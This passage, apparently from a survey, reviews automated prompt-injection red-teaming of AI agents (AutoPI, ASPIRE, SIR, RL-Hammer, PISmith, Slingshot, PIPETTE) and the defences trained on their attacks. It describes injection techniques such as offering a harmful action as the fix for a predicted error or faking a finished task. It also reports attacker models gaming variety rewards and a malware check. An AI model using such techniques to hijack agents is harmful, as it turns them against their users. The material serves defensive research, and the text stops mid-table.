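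Doing both on AgentDojo broke 70.6% of scenarios, only slightly more than the 68.2% broken by 600 reworkings of the seed, but it raised the number of techniques that worked from 20 to 32. For a tester with a good expert seed, a sweep is therefore useful mainly for finding other techniques that work.

The weak seed did slightly worse than the sweep, by two scenarios and one class. The sweep might have done better if the model that wrote the injections had not refused some of IPI Arena's goals. That model produced no usable line for 24% of the sweep's attempts on IPI Arena, and unbroken scenarios received 378 runs on average instead of 529.

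A seed that never worked unaided still led to 12 successes, much as GPTFuzzer's failed templates led to working jailbreaks. But AutoPI's strong and weak seeds are the same text used on different benchmarks, so the comparison shows the value of a seed that fits the scenarios and gives little evidence about the value of skilful writing. The benchmarks also differ in that most IPI Arena scenarios require the agent to hide the attack from the user, which AgentDojo doesn't. A cleaner experiment would test several seeds of different quality on the same scenarios.

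The sweep uses expert input too. People wrote the definition and example for each sub-technique, and the full version also began with the seed, which supplied nearly a quarter of its successes on AgentDojo.

### What the coverage figure depends on

AutoPI's attacks and the coverage metric are both based on PIAtlas, which could account for part of AutoPI's lead. Damianakis and Psounis checked this by comparing the injections' embeddings, which don't depend on the taxonomy. With one embedding model, injections from the full AutoPI and PIMiner were about equally varied, and with another, PIMiner's were more varied. AutoPI led with both models only on the scenarios the seed hadn't already broken. Its lead in variety is therefore less certain than the technique counts suggest. They haven't tested AutoPI with another taxonomy, which would change both the attacks and the scores.

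The counts also rely on automated labelling. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful injection three times without being told which attacker had written it, and a label counted if it appeared in at least two of the three passes. For Haiku 5.5, it had to appear in all three. By one author's judgement of disputed labels, about 11% of the sub-technique labels from a single pass were wrong, and the pass missed 13% of the labels it should have given. Voting should reduce these errors, but one false label can still add a technique to an attacker's total, because a technique needs only one success to count.

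Anthropic's safety filter also blocked 5.2% of the labelling calls, so the technique counts on Qwen leave out 10% of the scenarios PIMiner broke and 5% of those CtH broke. This may slightly understate both rivals' coverage.

The labels also show that the sweep's injections don't always use the intended technique. Of 132 AgentDojo scenarios that the sweep broke, 73% had an injection with the intended sub-technique, and 85% had one in the intended class.

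Real attacks combine techniques, which is a harder problem for AutoPI because it requests only one sub-technique at a time. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks and found that the median template used three techniques from two classes. AutoPI could miss a target that resists two techniques separately but fails when they are combined. Trying every pair would take 8,646 attempts per scenario, and trying every group of three would take 374,660, so testers would again have to choose what to try, which the short list was meant to avoid.

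Combining techniques also distorts the metric, because an injection that uses five techniques earns credit for all five even if four contributed nothing. On IPI Arena, each of PIMiner's injections carried about five technique labels, and each of AutoPI's carried fewer than two. Eight successes gave PIMiner 16.9 techniques and AutoPI 8.8. Removing one element at a time from a successful injection would show which techniques it needed, but would take many more agent runs.

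### ASPIRE and coverage of consequences

AutoPI takes the attacker's goal and the user's request from the benchmark, whereas ASPIRE, a system developed mainly at Google, chooses both itself (He, Mitra and colleagues, *ASPIRE*, 2026). It first lists the places where an outsider could plant text and the tools through which the agent could do damage. It then maps possible routes between them and updates this map after every test. One language-model "expert" proposes consequences that no test has yet confirmed, while another repairs attacks that almost worked and extends routes that have already worked.

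Each test combines a consequence (such as an unauthorised email), an injection method and a place for the planted text. A combination that succeeds at least once counts as a unique vulnerability. He and colleagues ran each expert alone and then both together against an agent using Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Version | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
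| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploit-only version had a higher success rate than the explore-only version but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. Some of this shortfall was built into the comparison, because the exploit-only version could work only on candidates from the initial survey. Each expert proposes at most eight tests per round, so if that limit also applied to the single-expert versions, the two experts together could propose up to twice as many tests per round as either one alone.

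The 96 vulnerabilities involve only six injection methods, and most of the variety comes from different consequences and places. The count still provides information about defences that the success rate does not provide. PIGuard lowered the success rate more than Spotlighting or MELON did on both benchmarks in the study, but MELON removed the most vulnerabilities, 18 compared with PIGuard's 12. All six methods still worked against every defence.

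Rival attackers succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests on the same agents, but they had to use fixed user requests. ASPIRE could write a request that led the agent to the planted text and pick a consequence that suited it. Developers can do this when testing their own agents, but outsiders can't. ASPIRE's success rate is therefore the share of its chosen tests that worked, which is not comparable with the share of scenarios AutoPI broke.

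### SIR and a library that grows from failures

AutoPI's list stays the same however many attacks fail, and the judge's feedback applies only to the line being reworked. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns failures into new entries that it can use on other tasks. It starts with 11 principles written by people, such as presenting a harmful action as a necessary first step. Its attacker model, Grok 4.3, usually combines two to four of these in one injection. When an attack fails, the same model identifies what stopped it and proposes a new principle for a shared library, which keeps the best five.

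The researchers tested SIR on 50 cases in which a computer-use agent reads a forum thread while setting up software, and the attacker controls one comment. An attack counted as a success only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and completed the user's task. Programs inspected the computer afterwards to check both conditions.

| Target | Fixed template, one attempt | Original principles, up to 10 attempts | With new principles, up to 10 attempts |
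|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

The last two columns have the same limit on attempts, so the difference between them shows the effect of learning from failures. The rates are uncertain because there were only 50 cases. The 95% interval for the 24% rate is 14% to 37%.

During the search, SIR sees the agent's actions and any reasoning that the model returns, which someone posting on a forum would not. Xiong and colleagues therefore froze the library and tried it once on each of 50 new cases, without feedback. The success rate rose from 28% with the original principles alone to 48% with the frozen library on Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% on Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. An attacker who had learned these principles on an accessible agent could use them in a single comment elsewhere.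 The new cases involved a different user task, but they came from the same benchmark and also used a forum comment, so it's unclear whether the principles would work in an email or a document.

One of the new principles is to predict an error that the agent will actually encounter and offer the harmful action as the fix. The agent often refuses at first, then sees the predicted error and starts to trust the advice. This principle refines one of the original 11, which presents the harmful action as the fix for a common error. Another new principle phrases the action as conditional advice instead of a command, which would probably count as indirect phrasing in PIAtlas. SIR learned when and how to use these ideas from the agent's refusals, but these two examples don't show that it can find a technique outside a good existing catalogue.

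## Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning: RL-Hammer and PISmith

A trained attacker model stores what it has learned in its weights, whereas AutoPI and SIR work from written lists of techniques and principles. After training, the model can write an attack for a new scenario without a new search. But training takes thousands of attempts, and the attacker learns little unless some of them succeed.

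### How rewards change the attacker

The attacker model receives a goal, such as getting the target to send a file to a stranger, and writes several attacks. The training program runs the target on each attack and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. It then adjusts the attacker's weights so that the attacker is more likely to write attacks like the successful ones.

Many recent attackers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that AI developers also use to train models in mathematics and programming. GRPO compares several attempts at the same goal and gives each one an advantage:

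A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the whole group. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in that attack, and a negative one lowers it.

In a group of eight attacks with one success, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If four of the eight had succeeded, each success would have an advantage of only 1, so rare successes change the weights more. But if all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the attacker learns nothing from that group, even if one attack came close.

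An attacker with a 1% success rate has about an 8% chance (1 − 0.99⁸) of at least one success in a group of eight attempts. The other 92% of groups use up queries without providing a training signal. At a 0.1% success rate, fewer than one group in 100 contains a success. This problem, called sparse reward, is a form of the attainability problem. A working attack may exist, and the model may be able to write it, but training can't reinforce an attack the model never generates.

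### RL-Hammer: training on an easy and a hard target together

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker called RL-Hammer from Llama 3.1 8B without any example attacks. They used InjecAgent, a set of prompt injection scenarios in which the agent has only two tools, one for the user's task and one that the attacker wants it to use. Attackers trained with ordinary GRPO reached an attack success rate (ASR) of about 60% against an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, but stayed near zero against commercial and defended models. Training against the undefended Llama first didn't help, because the attacker became too specialised in attacking it.

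However, some attacks from the middle of training on the easy model also worked on a hard one, so the team trained the attacker on both models at once. An attack earned full reward if it broke both models and partial reward if it broke only one.

Suppose the partial reward is 0.5, and in a group of eight attacks, two break only the easy model and the other six fail. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the two attacks get the same advantage as they would with a full reward. If a third attack breaks both models, its advantage is about 2.12, compared with 0.71 for each of the two partial successes. The easy model thus provides a signal at the start, and attacks that also break the hard model get the largest advantage once they appear.

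Wen and colleagues also removed the KL term, a standard penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty preserves general abilities that an attacker doesn't need, and even a weak version limited the attacker's success. Finally, they required the attacker to mark where each attack began and ended, because otherwise its attacks became very long and repetitive.

The table gives attack success rates on 100 test scenarios. The last column shows the highest rate for any attacker not trained on that row's target.

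| Target | Untrained attacker | Trained on this target | Best attacker trained on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 92% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 92% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 83% | 36% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 77% | 38% |

Wen and colleagues claim a success rate of at least 80% on every target, but their results for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet are lower. The last column slightly overstates success because it reports the best attacker for each target, chosen after the test. It still shows how much RL-Hammer depends on access to the model it attacks. Someone who had to train the attacker on other models would have had almost no success against GPT-5.

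Training RL-Hammer takes many queries. Wen and colleagues don't give a total, but 310 training goals with eight attacks each, repeated 40 times, come to about 99,000 attacks, each sent to at least two models. They acknowledge that a provider might notice so many hostile queries and ban the account. A model's developer doesn't face that risk, so RL-Hammer's results are a better guide to what a developer could find than to what an outsider could do.

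On AgentDojo, where agents have many more tools, RL-Hammer's success rate was 51% against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents' own limitations account for part of the drop. When the researchers gave the agents the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, GPT-4o achieved it only 63% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40%.

### PISmith: learning more from rare successes

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) tried to train an attacker on a hard target without also using an easy one. They found that GRPO fails in two ways when successes are rare. The attacker copies the few attacks that work, so its attempts become too similar for it to find better ones. And even if it keeps exploring, it learns too little from each success.

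PISmith counters the loss of variety by rewarding entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The bonus applies only when entropy falls below a set level, because a constant bonus would push the attacker towards random text. The bonus is ten times stronger when every attack fails than when at least half succeed.

PISmith also multiplies the advantage of successful attacks by up to five while they are rare. In ordinary GRPO, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so if one attack in eight succeeds, the seven failures together count as much as the success. PISmith multiplies the success's advantage by 4 in this case, raising it from 2.65 to about 10.6, and leaves each failure at −0.38. The multiplier has no effect when every attack in a group fails, because every advantage is then zero, so PISmith relies on the entropy bonus to keep the attacker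 trying different attacks.

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 100 question-answering cases and tested it on 1,700 cases from 13 benchmarks. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model that Meta trained to ignore injected instructions. The table shows the success rate per attempt for the trained attackers and per completed search for the other three. "Strategy search" rewrites an attack using a library of strategies and refines it after each failure.

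| Attacker | Success rate | Cases broken within ten attempts | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 11% | – | 82,110 |
| PAIR | 16% | – | 74,460 |
| Strategy search | 21% | – | 194,140 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 5% | 13% | 32,000 |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% | 47,000 |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% | 32,000 |

Yin and colleagues then removed each part of PISmith in turn. The success rate was 9% without the entropy bonus and 57% without the multiplier. So the multiplier did little until the attacker produced varied attempts, but made a large difference after that. The 5% for ordinary GRPO isn't an exact baseline for these tests, because that version also kept the KL penalty.

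RL-Hammer may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. Its training involved 15,000 attacks, about a sixth of the number implied by its developers' settings. RL-Hammer came much closer to PISmith on InjecAgent, where the team trained both attackers on the benchmark itself. Its success rates on four targets were 86% to 98%, compared with 95% to 100% for PISmith.

PISmith used fewer queries in total than TAP partly because there were so many test cases. It used 15,000 queries for training and then ten per case, while TAP needed no training but used about 48 queries per case, so PISmith uses fewer only above about 390 cases. For 100 cases, TAP would need about 4,800 queries and PISmith 16,000, although TAP would succeed on far fewer of them. Half of RL-Hammer's 30,000 training queries went to the undefended model, which a tester can run locally without the target's developer noticing.

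Training also mattered less against weaker defences. On a small Qwen3 model with no defence, or with only a reminder or warning added to the prompt, strategy search succeeded in 97% to 99% of cases, while PISmith succeeded in 91% to 92% of single attempts. A tester with a good library of strategies may not need to train an attacker for targets like these.

PISmith also had some human help. For the question-answering tests, its instructions were to disguise the injected task as an update to the user's task, and the other trained attackers in the comparison had the same instructions. PISmith therefore didn't have to discover this technique, only to find wording that made it work.

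PISmith succeeded more often when its training data was more varied. Training it on 300 cases from three benchmarks, instead of 100 from one, raised its success rate against Meta-SecAlign from 87% to 99%. On AgentDojo, adding training scenarios from a second agent benchmark raised its success rate against GPT-5-nano from 24% to 52%. The researchers attribute the gains to the wider range of data, but tripling the number of examples may also have contributed to the first gain.

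The AgentDojo scores may also be somewhat too high, because the team trained on half of the injection tasks in the office suite and then tested on the whole benchmark. Up to about 30% of the test scenarios could have appeared in training. Yin and colleagues suggest that an attacker like PISmith could train alongside its target, as OpenAI's GPT-Red does.

### Slingshot: choosing tasks at the right difficulty

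Another way to handle sparse reward is to train on tasks where the attacker already succeeds occasionally. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) used this approach to train Slingshot, an attacker that talks directly to an agent and tries to get the agent to use its tools for a purpose it would normally refuse. Because Slingshot participates openly in the conversation, its attacks are closer to jailbreaks than to the instruction hidden in the gardening newsletter.

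The researchers wrote scenarios by hand for AgentDojo's simulated environments, then changed names, details and phrasing to produce 575 tasks. For training, they chose 70 tasks on which the untrained attacker succeeded 6% to 20% of the time and most failures were refusals. At those rates, between 39% and 83% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success.

They also had a judge model score how coherent each attack was, so that the attacker could learn even when every attempt failed. Without that score, the final success rate was 58.5% instead of 67.0%. As with RL-Hammer, the attacker trained on an easier and a harder target. Both were the same model, but the harder one was instructed to be alert to security risks.

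Slingshot is a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, and its main target was the larger Qwen2.5-32B. On 41 test tasks, 67.0% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 1.7% for the same model before training. It broke an estimated 80.4% of the tasks within ten attempts, up from 15.0%. The target refused 10.0% of the time, down from 66.8%. Training took 156 GPU hours.

Nellessen and Kachman chose the 41 tasks because the untrained attacker almost always failed on them, so the 1.7% is low by design. The 67.0% is a valid measurement of Slingshot's performance on those tasks, but the gap between the two figures would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of tasks. Some test tasks may also be close variants of training tasks, since both sets came from the same collection of hand-written scenarios.

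Slingshot learned to write short texts of about 70 tokens that read like system instructions and demanded strict compliance. The researchers had expected it to learn elaborate social engineering. A version limited to one message reached a peak success rate of 73.1% during training, close to the 77.4% of a version that could send three.

Slingshot's short attacks differ from the human jailbreaks in the Scale AI study, most of which took more than one turn. But three messages leave little room for the gradual approach that many of those red-teamers used. Training also reinforces whatever works soonest, so the short attacks show only that persuasion was unnecessary against this target, and it might still have worked.

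The same attacks had very uneven results on other models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, Slingshot succeeded 56.0% of the time, compared with 40.7% for the untrained attacker with a plain, non-adversarial prompt. Training made more difference on DeepSeek V3.1, where it raised the success rate from 26.1% to 57.8%. On GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku, Slingshot almost never succeeded and did slightly worse than the untrained attacker. Training had made it better at attacking one model and others with similar weaknesses, but worse at attacking models that resist direct commands.

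### Training for variety

Slingshot's uniform attacks are another case of mode collapse, the problem that Perez and colleagues met in 2022. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at OpenAI to prevent it by separating the choice of goals from the writing of attacks. A language model first produced a long and varied list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging success. The attacker then trained on the whole list, and its reward depended partly on another model's answer to the relevant question.

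Separate questions also made it possible to train on indirect prompt injections, since no general classifier can recognise a successful one. An agent that adds a link to its reply may be following the user's instructions or an attacker's, so the judge has to be given the attacker's goal.

The attacker still tended to reuse one style across different goals, so the team had it make five attempts in a row at each goal and rewarded later attempts for succeeding and for differing from earlier ones. To measure style separately from subject, they removed the part of each attack's embedding that corresponded to the goals and compared what was left. They multiplied the rewards so that the attacker couldn't do well by ignoring one.

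An untrained attacker's injections succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo 2% of the time. The rate was 32% after training with a question for each goal, 42% with the series of attempts, and 35% when the variety reward was based only on style. The table gives the results for jailbreaks, where a higher variety score means that successive attacks differed more in style.

| Training method | Broke general content rules | Achieved the assigned goal | Variety of style |
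|---|---|---|---|
| General reward only | 96% | 0% | 0.05 |
| General reward plus a bonus for novelty | 69% | 1% | 0.21 |
| Separate question for each goal | 89% | 15% | 0.31 |
| The same, with a series of attempts | 86% | 3% | 0.38 |
| The same, with variety based on style | 79% | 3% | 0.48 |

The attackers trained for variety succeeded somewhat less often, but their attacks were much less repetitive. The attacks also had little to do with their assigned goals. For jailbreaks, the success reward averaged two scores, one for the assigned goal and one from OpenAI's moderation filter, and the filter was easier to satisfy. The attacker with an ASR of 79% therefore reliably elicited some kind of unsafe reply, but rarely the one requested. Beutel and colleagues also report large differences between training runs with the same settings.

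Later work on RL-Hammer shows that an attacker can easily earn a reward for variety without becoming more varied. When Wen and colleagues rewarded differences in wording, the attacker changed capital letters and swapped words. When the reward depended on meaning, it added unrelated questions before the same attack. An automated judge's similarity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.96 to 0.01, although the researchers could see that the underlying strategy was the same.

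Separate training runs converged on different strategies, such as a polite request in one and a forceful command in another. A tester could therefore get some variety by training several attackers, but each would need its own training run, and another run might not find a new technique.

### Seeds written by models and by people

The attackers described so far mostly train for one kind of attack. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker meant to pursue any goal stated in ordinary language, including goals absent from its training. For each goal, the NVIDIA team had a large Qwen3 model write specific examples and ways of disguising the request, then combined these seeds in different ways to produce 36,220 training prompts. The same model wrote five yes-or-no questions for each goal, which a judge used to decide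 the reward.

The attacker began as Qwen3-8B. Training raised its success rate from 33.9% to 85% on goals it had seen in training, which were mostly to produce offensive text. On unseen goals, such as producing malware or code that depends on non-existent software packages, the rate rose from 20.9% to 29.4%. These figures are for the version that did best in validation. Another version reached 37.8% on the unseen goals.

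The improvement was much smaller on unseen goals than on seen ones, though the measurements also differed. A language model judged attacks on the seen goals, while fixed programs from garak, NVIDIA's scanner, checked attacks on the unseen ones. For some unseen goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero because the seeds had drifted from the original goal, so the attacks aimed at something the program didn't check for. A person reviewing the seeds could have caught this before training.

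The garak programs caused a different problem in earlier experiments, where the researchers used them as rewards and trained the attacker on one goal at a time. The malware check only looked for code in the reply, so the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes. Training on many goals with written questions produced more detailed attacks and less of this behaviour. Padmakumar and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the attacks would be useful for training a defence.

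They also didn't train a version without seeds, so the results don't show how much the seeds contributed. None of these five studies compares the same trained attacker with and without human-written attacks. People contributed in other ways. Beutel and colleagues took their jailbreak goals from earlier conversations by human red-teamers, Nellessen and Kachman wrote their original scenarios, and Yin and colleagues put a tactic into the attacker's instructions.

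Wen and colleagues made the closest comparison, testing RL-Hammer against Jailbreak-R1, an attacker whose training began with a curated set of examples. On a standard set of harmful requests to GPT-4o, RL-Hammer succeeded 99% of the time and Jailbreak-R1 47% within ten attempts. An attacker can therefore do well without such examples. But the two systems also differ in their training methods, so the result doesn't show that the examples were useless or harmful.

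Human seeds should help at the start of training. If a seed raised the attacker's initial success rate from 0.1% to 5%, the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success would rise from under 1% to about 34%. The attacker would then waste far fewer queries before it began to learn. But it might also settle on the seed's technique, much as AutoPI's reworked attacks stayed close to a strong seed.

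## When more successful attacks train a weaker defence: the PIPETTE experiments

In adversarial training, a model learns to resist the attacks that a red-teamer has collected. In experiments with RL-Hammer and PISmith, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a case in which the more successful attacker produced the weaker defence, even though an attacker that breaks more scenarios supplies more training examples.

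### Two collections of attacks

The team ran both attackers against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 560 scenarios from AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo with shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. They kept every injection that succeeded during the attackers' training. Against Qwen, PISmith broke 68.75% of the scenarios at least once and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282, although it made twice as many attempts. The two were much closer on Llama, where PISmith broke 27.32% and RL-Hammer 25.18%.

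The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the agent to copy the actions it had taken on the same task without an injection. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempted the task with the injection present and was rewarded only if it finished the user's task and ignored the attacker's.

They tested the eight resulting agents on 40 AgentDojo scenarios with three attacks that were in neither collection. ChatInject is a set of fixed texts that imitate chat markers. The other two, TAP and a genetic search from Nasr and colleagues, adapt to the target and had about 250 attempts per scenario. The table gives each agent's highest attack success rate (ASR) across the three attacks, with the number of scenarios in brackets, and its benign utility on 97 user tasks.

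| Agent and training method | ASR after RL-Hammer's attacks | ASR after PISmith's attacks | Benign utility, RL-Hammer | Benign utility, PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 29.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 15.5% | 16.5% |

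PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. The exception was Qwen with supervised fine-tuning.

### How strong the pattern is

Only one of the four gaps is large. The others amount to one or two scenarios out of 40, and one of those points the other way, so the case for a weaker defence depends on Qwen with reinforcement learning. If the 19 and 11 broken scenarios came from two independent samples of 40, the usual test would give

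z = (0.475 − 0.275) / √(0.375 × 0.625 × (1/40 + 1/40)) ≈ 1.85

A gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so it is not quite statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

The samples aren't independent, because both agents faced the same 40 scenarios. A paired test, which counts only the scenarios where the two agents differed, would be more suitable. If every scenario that broke the RL-Hammer-trained agent also broke the other one, the agents differed on eight scenarios, all in the same direction, and the probability of a split this uneven by chance would be under 1%. If no scenario broke both agents, they differed on 30, split 19 to 11, and the probability would be about 20%. The paper lists the 40 scenarios but doesn't give the outcome of each one, so nobody can run this test from the published results.

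The scenarios also resemble each other. All ten from the Slack workspace share one attacker goal, as do seven of the ten from the travel agency, and the 40 scenarios have only 17 distinct goals. They therefore provide less information than 40 unrelated scenarios would. He and colleagues chose them from scenarios where a static attack had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen model, and describe the results as a stress test, not an estimate for AgentDojo as a whole.

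Part of the gap could also come from differences in how many tasks the agents completed. The RL-Hammer-trained Qwen agent completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks and the PISmith-trained one 60.8%. An agent that gives up more often will also carry out fewer of the attacker's tasks. This probably explains some of the low attack success rates after supervised fine-tuning of Llama, since those agents completed only about 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2% before training.

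The experiment therefore suggests that a more successful attacker can train a weaker defence. It is stronger evidence for the more modest conclusion that breaking twice as many training scenarios and collecting two-thirds more attacks didn't reliably make the agent safer.

### One technique in many wordings

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith's extra successes came from applying the same few techniques to more scenarios. Both attackers can encourage variety, but they measure it by an attack's text rather than by how the attack works. PISmith's entropy bonus depends only on token probabilities, and shrinks once enough attacks succeed. RL-Hammer's optional diversity rewards compare whole injections, so changed capitals and irrelevant questions could earn them. Two uses of the same technique can also look quite different in these comparisons because they contain different email addresses,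 account numbers and other task details.

To look for repetition beneath the wording, the team had a small language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out the details of the task. They turned the descriptions into embeddings and used dictionary learning, which looks for a small set of components that can be combined to reproduce all of them. It minimises

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

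where the columns of X are the descriptions, the columns of D are the components (32 in this case) and Γ contains the weights for combining them. The first term penalises poor reproductions. The second penalises large weights, so that each description uses only a few components. One component the team found was pretending that the user's task is finished and then resetting the agent's instructions. Another was presenting the attacker's goal as an item on a list of outstanding work.

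For any new injection, the program finds the components closest to the injection's description. A second language model then grades from 1 to 5 how completely those components explain the injection. The explainability score is this grade rescaled to between 0 and 1.

The team divided each attacker's training into 25-step stretches and built nine dictionaries, each from all the successes up to that point. They then scored the ChatInject injections against each dictionary. If an attacker had kept finding techniques relevant to ChatInject, the scores would have kept rising. RL-Hammer's scores levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down after the second dictionary.

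This supports the idea of mode collapse at the level of techniques, which would explain why the agents learned so little from thousands of further attacks. It doesn't explain why PISmith's collection did worse than RL-Hammer's, because both attackers stopped improving. He and colleagues say they haven't shown that low coverage is the only cause, and nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement. ChatInject is also a single family of attacks, so a dictionary could explain it poorly and still cover many other techniques.

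### A reward for unexplained successes

PIPETTE's attacker, PIPETTE-Red, uses the same score during training. Besides the ordinary reward for success, each injection earns a coverage reward:

coverage reward = success × (1 − explainability score)

Success is 1 or 0, so an unfamiliar injection that fails earns nothing, and the attacker can't profit from writing gibberish.

Suppose the attacker makes six attempts at the tulip entry in the gardening newsletter, and the dictionary already contains the trick of pretending the user's task is finished. Three attempts succeed using that trick in different words. A fourth succeeds with a technique that no component of the dictionary explains, and two fail. PIPETTE-Red computes a separate advantage for each reward, as in GRPO, and adds them with a weight of 1 for success and 0.5 for coverage.

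| Attempts | Success | Explainability score | Coverage reward | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rewordings of the known trick | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.48 |
| One new technique | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.83 |
| Two failures | 0 | any | 0 | −1.64 |

With the success reward alone, each of the four successes would have an advantage of 0.71. The coverage reward makes the new technique count almost four times as much as each rewording. PIPETTE-Red rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps, adding successful injections that scored below 0.5. Once the new technique is in the dictionary, repeating it earns no more than repeating the old trick. Earlier entries stay, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by returning to an earlier technique.

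Language models still describe and grade each technique to set the reward, so an attacker might learn to make a familiar technique look new to them, as RL-Hammer did with its automated judge. Human readers would need to compare a sample of highly rewarded injections to rule this out.

### What the new collection changed

PIPETTE-Red broke 70.54% of the training scenarios on Qwen and 41.07% on Llama, more than either earlier attacker. Agents trained on its attacks also resisted unseen attacks better in all four setups. On Qwen, the three unseen attacks broke at most 8 of the 40 scenarios after reinforcement learning, compared with 11 for the better of the two earlier collections, and at most 1 after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 5. On Llama, they broke at most 4 after reinforcement learning, compared with 10, and at most 2 after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 6. The agents trained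 on PIPETTE-Red's attacks also kept more of their benign utility in most cases, so the lower attack success rates don't come from agents simply doing less.

The four improvements are not independent evidence, since the setups share their test scenarios and each collection was used in two of them. The attackers also differed in more than the coverage reward. RL-Hammer and PISmith worked on four scenarios per training step, or fewer than two visits to each of the 560 scenarios. PIPETTE-Red worked on 12 per step, or more than five visits to each, with fewer attempts per visit. It also collected more attacks, 8,299 on Qwen. Its attacker first practised on some of AgentDojo's weaker ready-made injections to learn the output format, which gave it a few human-written examples to start from. Any of these differences could have made its collection more useful. The natural control would have been PIPETTE-Red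 with the coverage reward switched off.

The same four researchers came closer to such a control in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a related defence called ReTA. They ran RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B with and without a similar dictionary reward, and trained a new agent on the attacks from each stretch of 50 steps. Without the reward, ChatInject's success rate against these agents rose from 20% for the first stretch to 25% for the fifth. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. The trend favours the reward, but the final rates differ by only five points, and the fall looks steep mainly because the rate for the first stretch was so high.

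### What the different defence training adds

The second half of PIPETTE, called PIPETTE-Blue, changes how the agent learns. Before each action, the agent writes out whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it and whether every planned tool call serves the user's task. A judge model rewards it for making these checks.

A further reward applies to individual tokens. The program compares how likely the agent would be to write each token if told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if told to obey it, and rewards tokens that are likelier in the first case. This feedback can distinguish an agent that gives up halfway from one that obeys the attacker, whereas an ordinary reward for the whole task scores both the same.

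The Llama results give a rough idea of how much each half of PIPETTE contributes.

| Attacks used | Defence training | Worst ASR | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer's | Reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 29.9% |
| PIPETTE-Red's | Reinforcement learning | 10.0% | 35.1% |
| PIPETTE-Red's | PIPETTE-Blue | 2.5% (TAP and genetic search only) | 41.2% |

Changing the attacks accounts for 15 points of the 22.5-point fall in ASR and about half of the gain in benign utility. Part of this effect may be due to the differences in sampling and size. Changing the defence training brought benign utility back to 40.2%, its level before any training. The team didn't train PIPETTE-Blue on the RL-Hammer or PISmith collections, so it is unknown whether the new defence training would have done nearly as well with less varied attacks.

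He and colleagues also tested PIPETTE-Blue on Qwen with parts removed, keeping the attacks the same. Reinforcement learning with the task reward alone cut ChatInject's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the two checks lowered it to 2.4%, and adding the token reward lowered it to 1.4%. The checks had a larger effect on how often the agent completed the user's request under attack, which rose from 45.5% to 56.9% of tasks. The token reward's main effect was on benign utility, which rose from 60.8% to 64.9%, a difference of four tasks out of 97. Against this one fixed attack, most of the protection came from ordinary training on the collected attacks, and the additions mostly helped the agent remain useful.

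The complete system also defended larger models well. The next table compares PIPETTE, under the genetic search, with the undefended model and with another defence trained into the same model. That other defence is Meta-SecAlign on Llama. On Qwen3.6-27B it is SecOPD, which trains an agent to act as it would have without the injection. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is already trained to rank instructions by source, so its "undefended" row includes a defence.

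| Model | Version | ASR | User's task completed under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Undefended | 17.5% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
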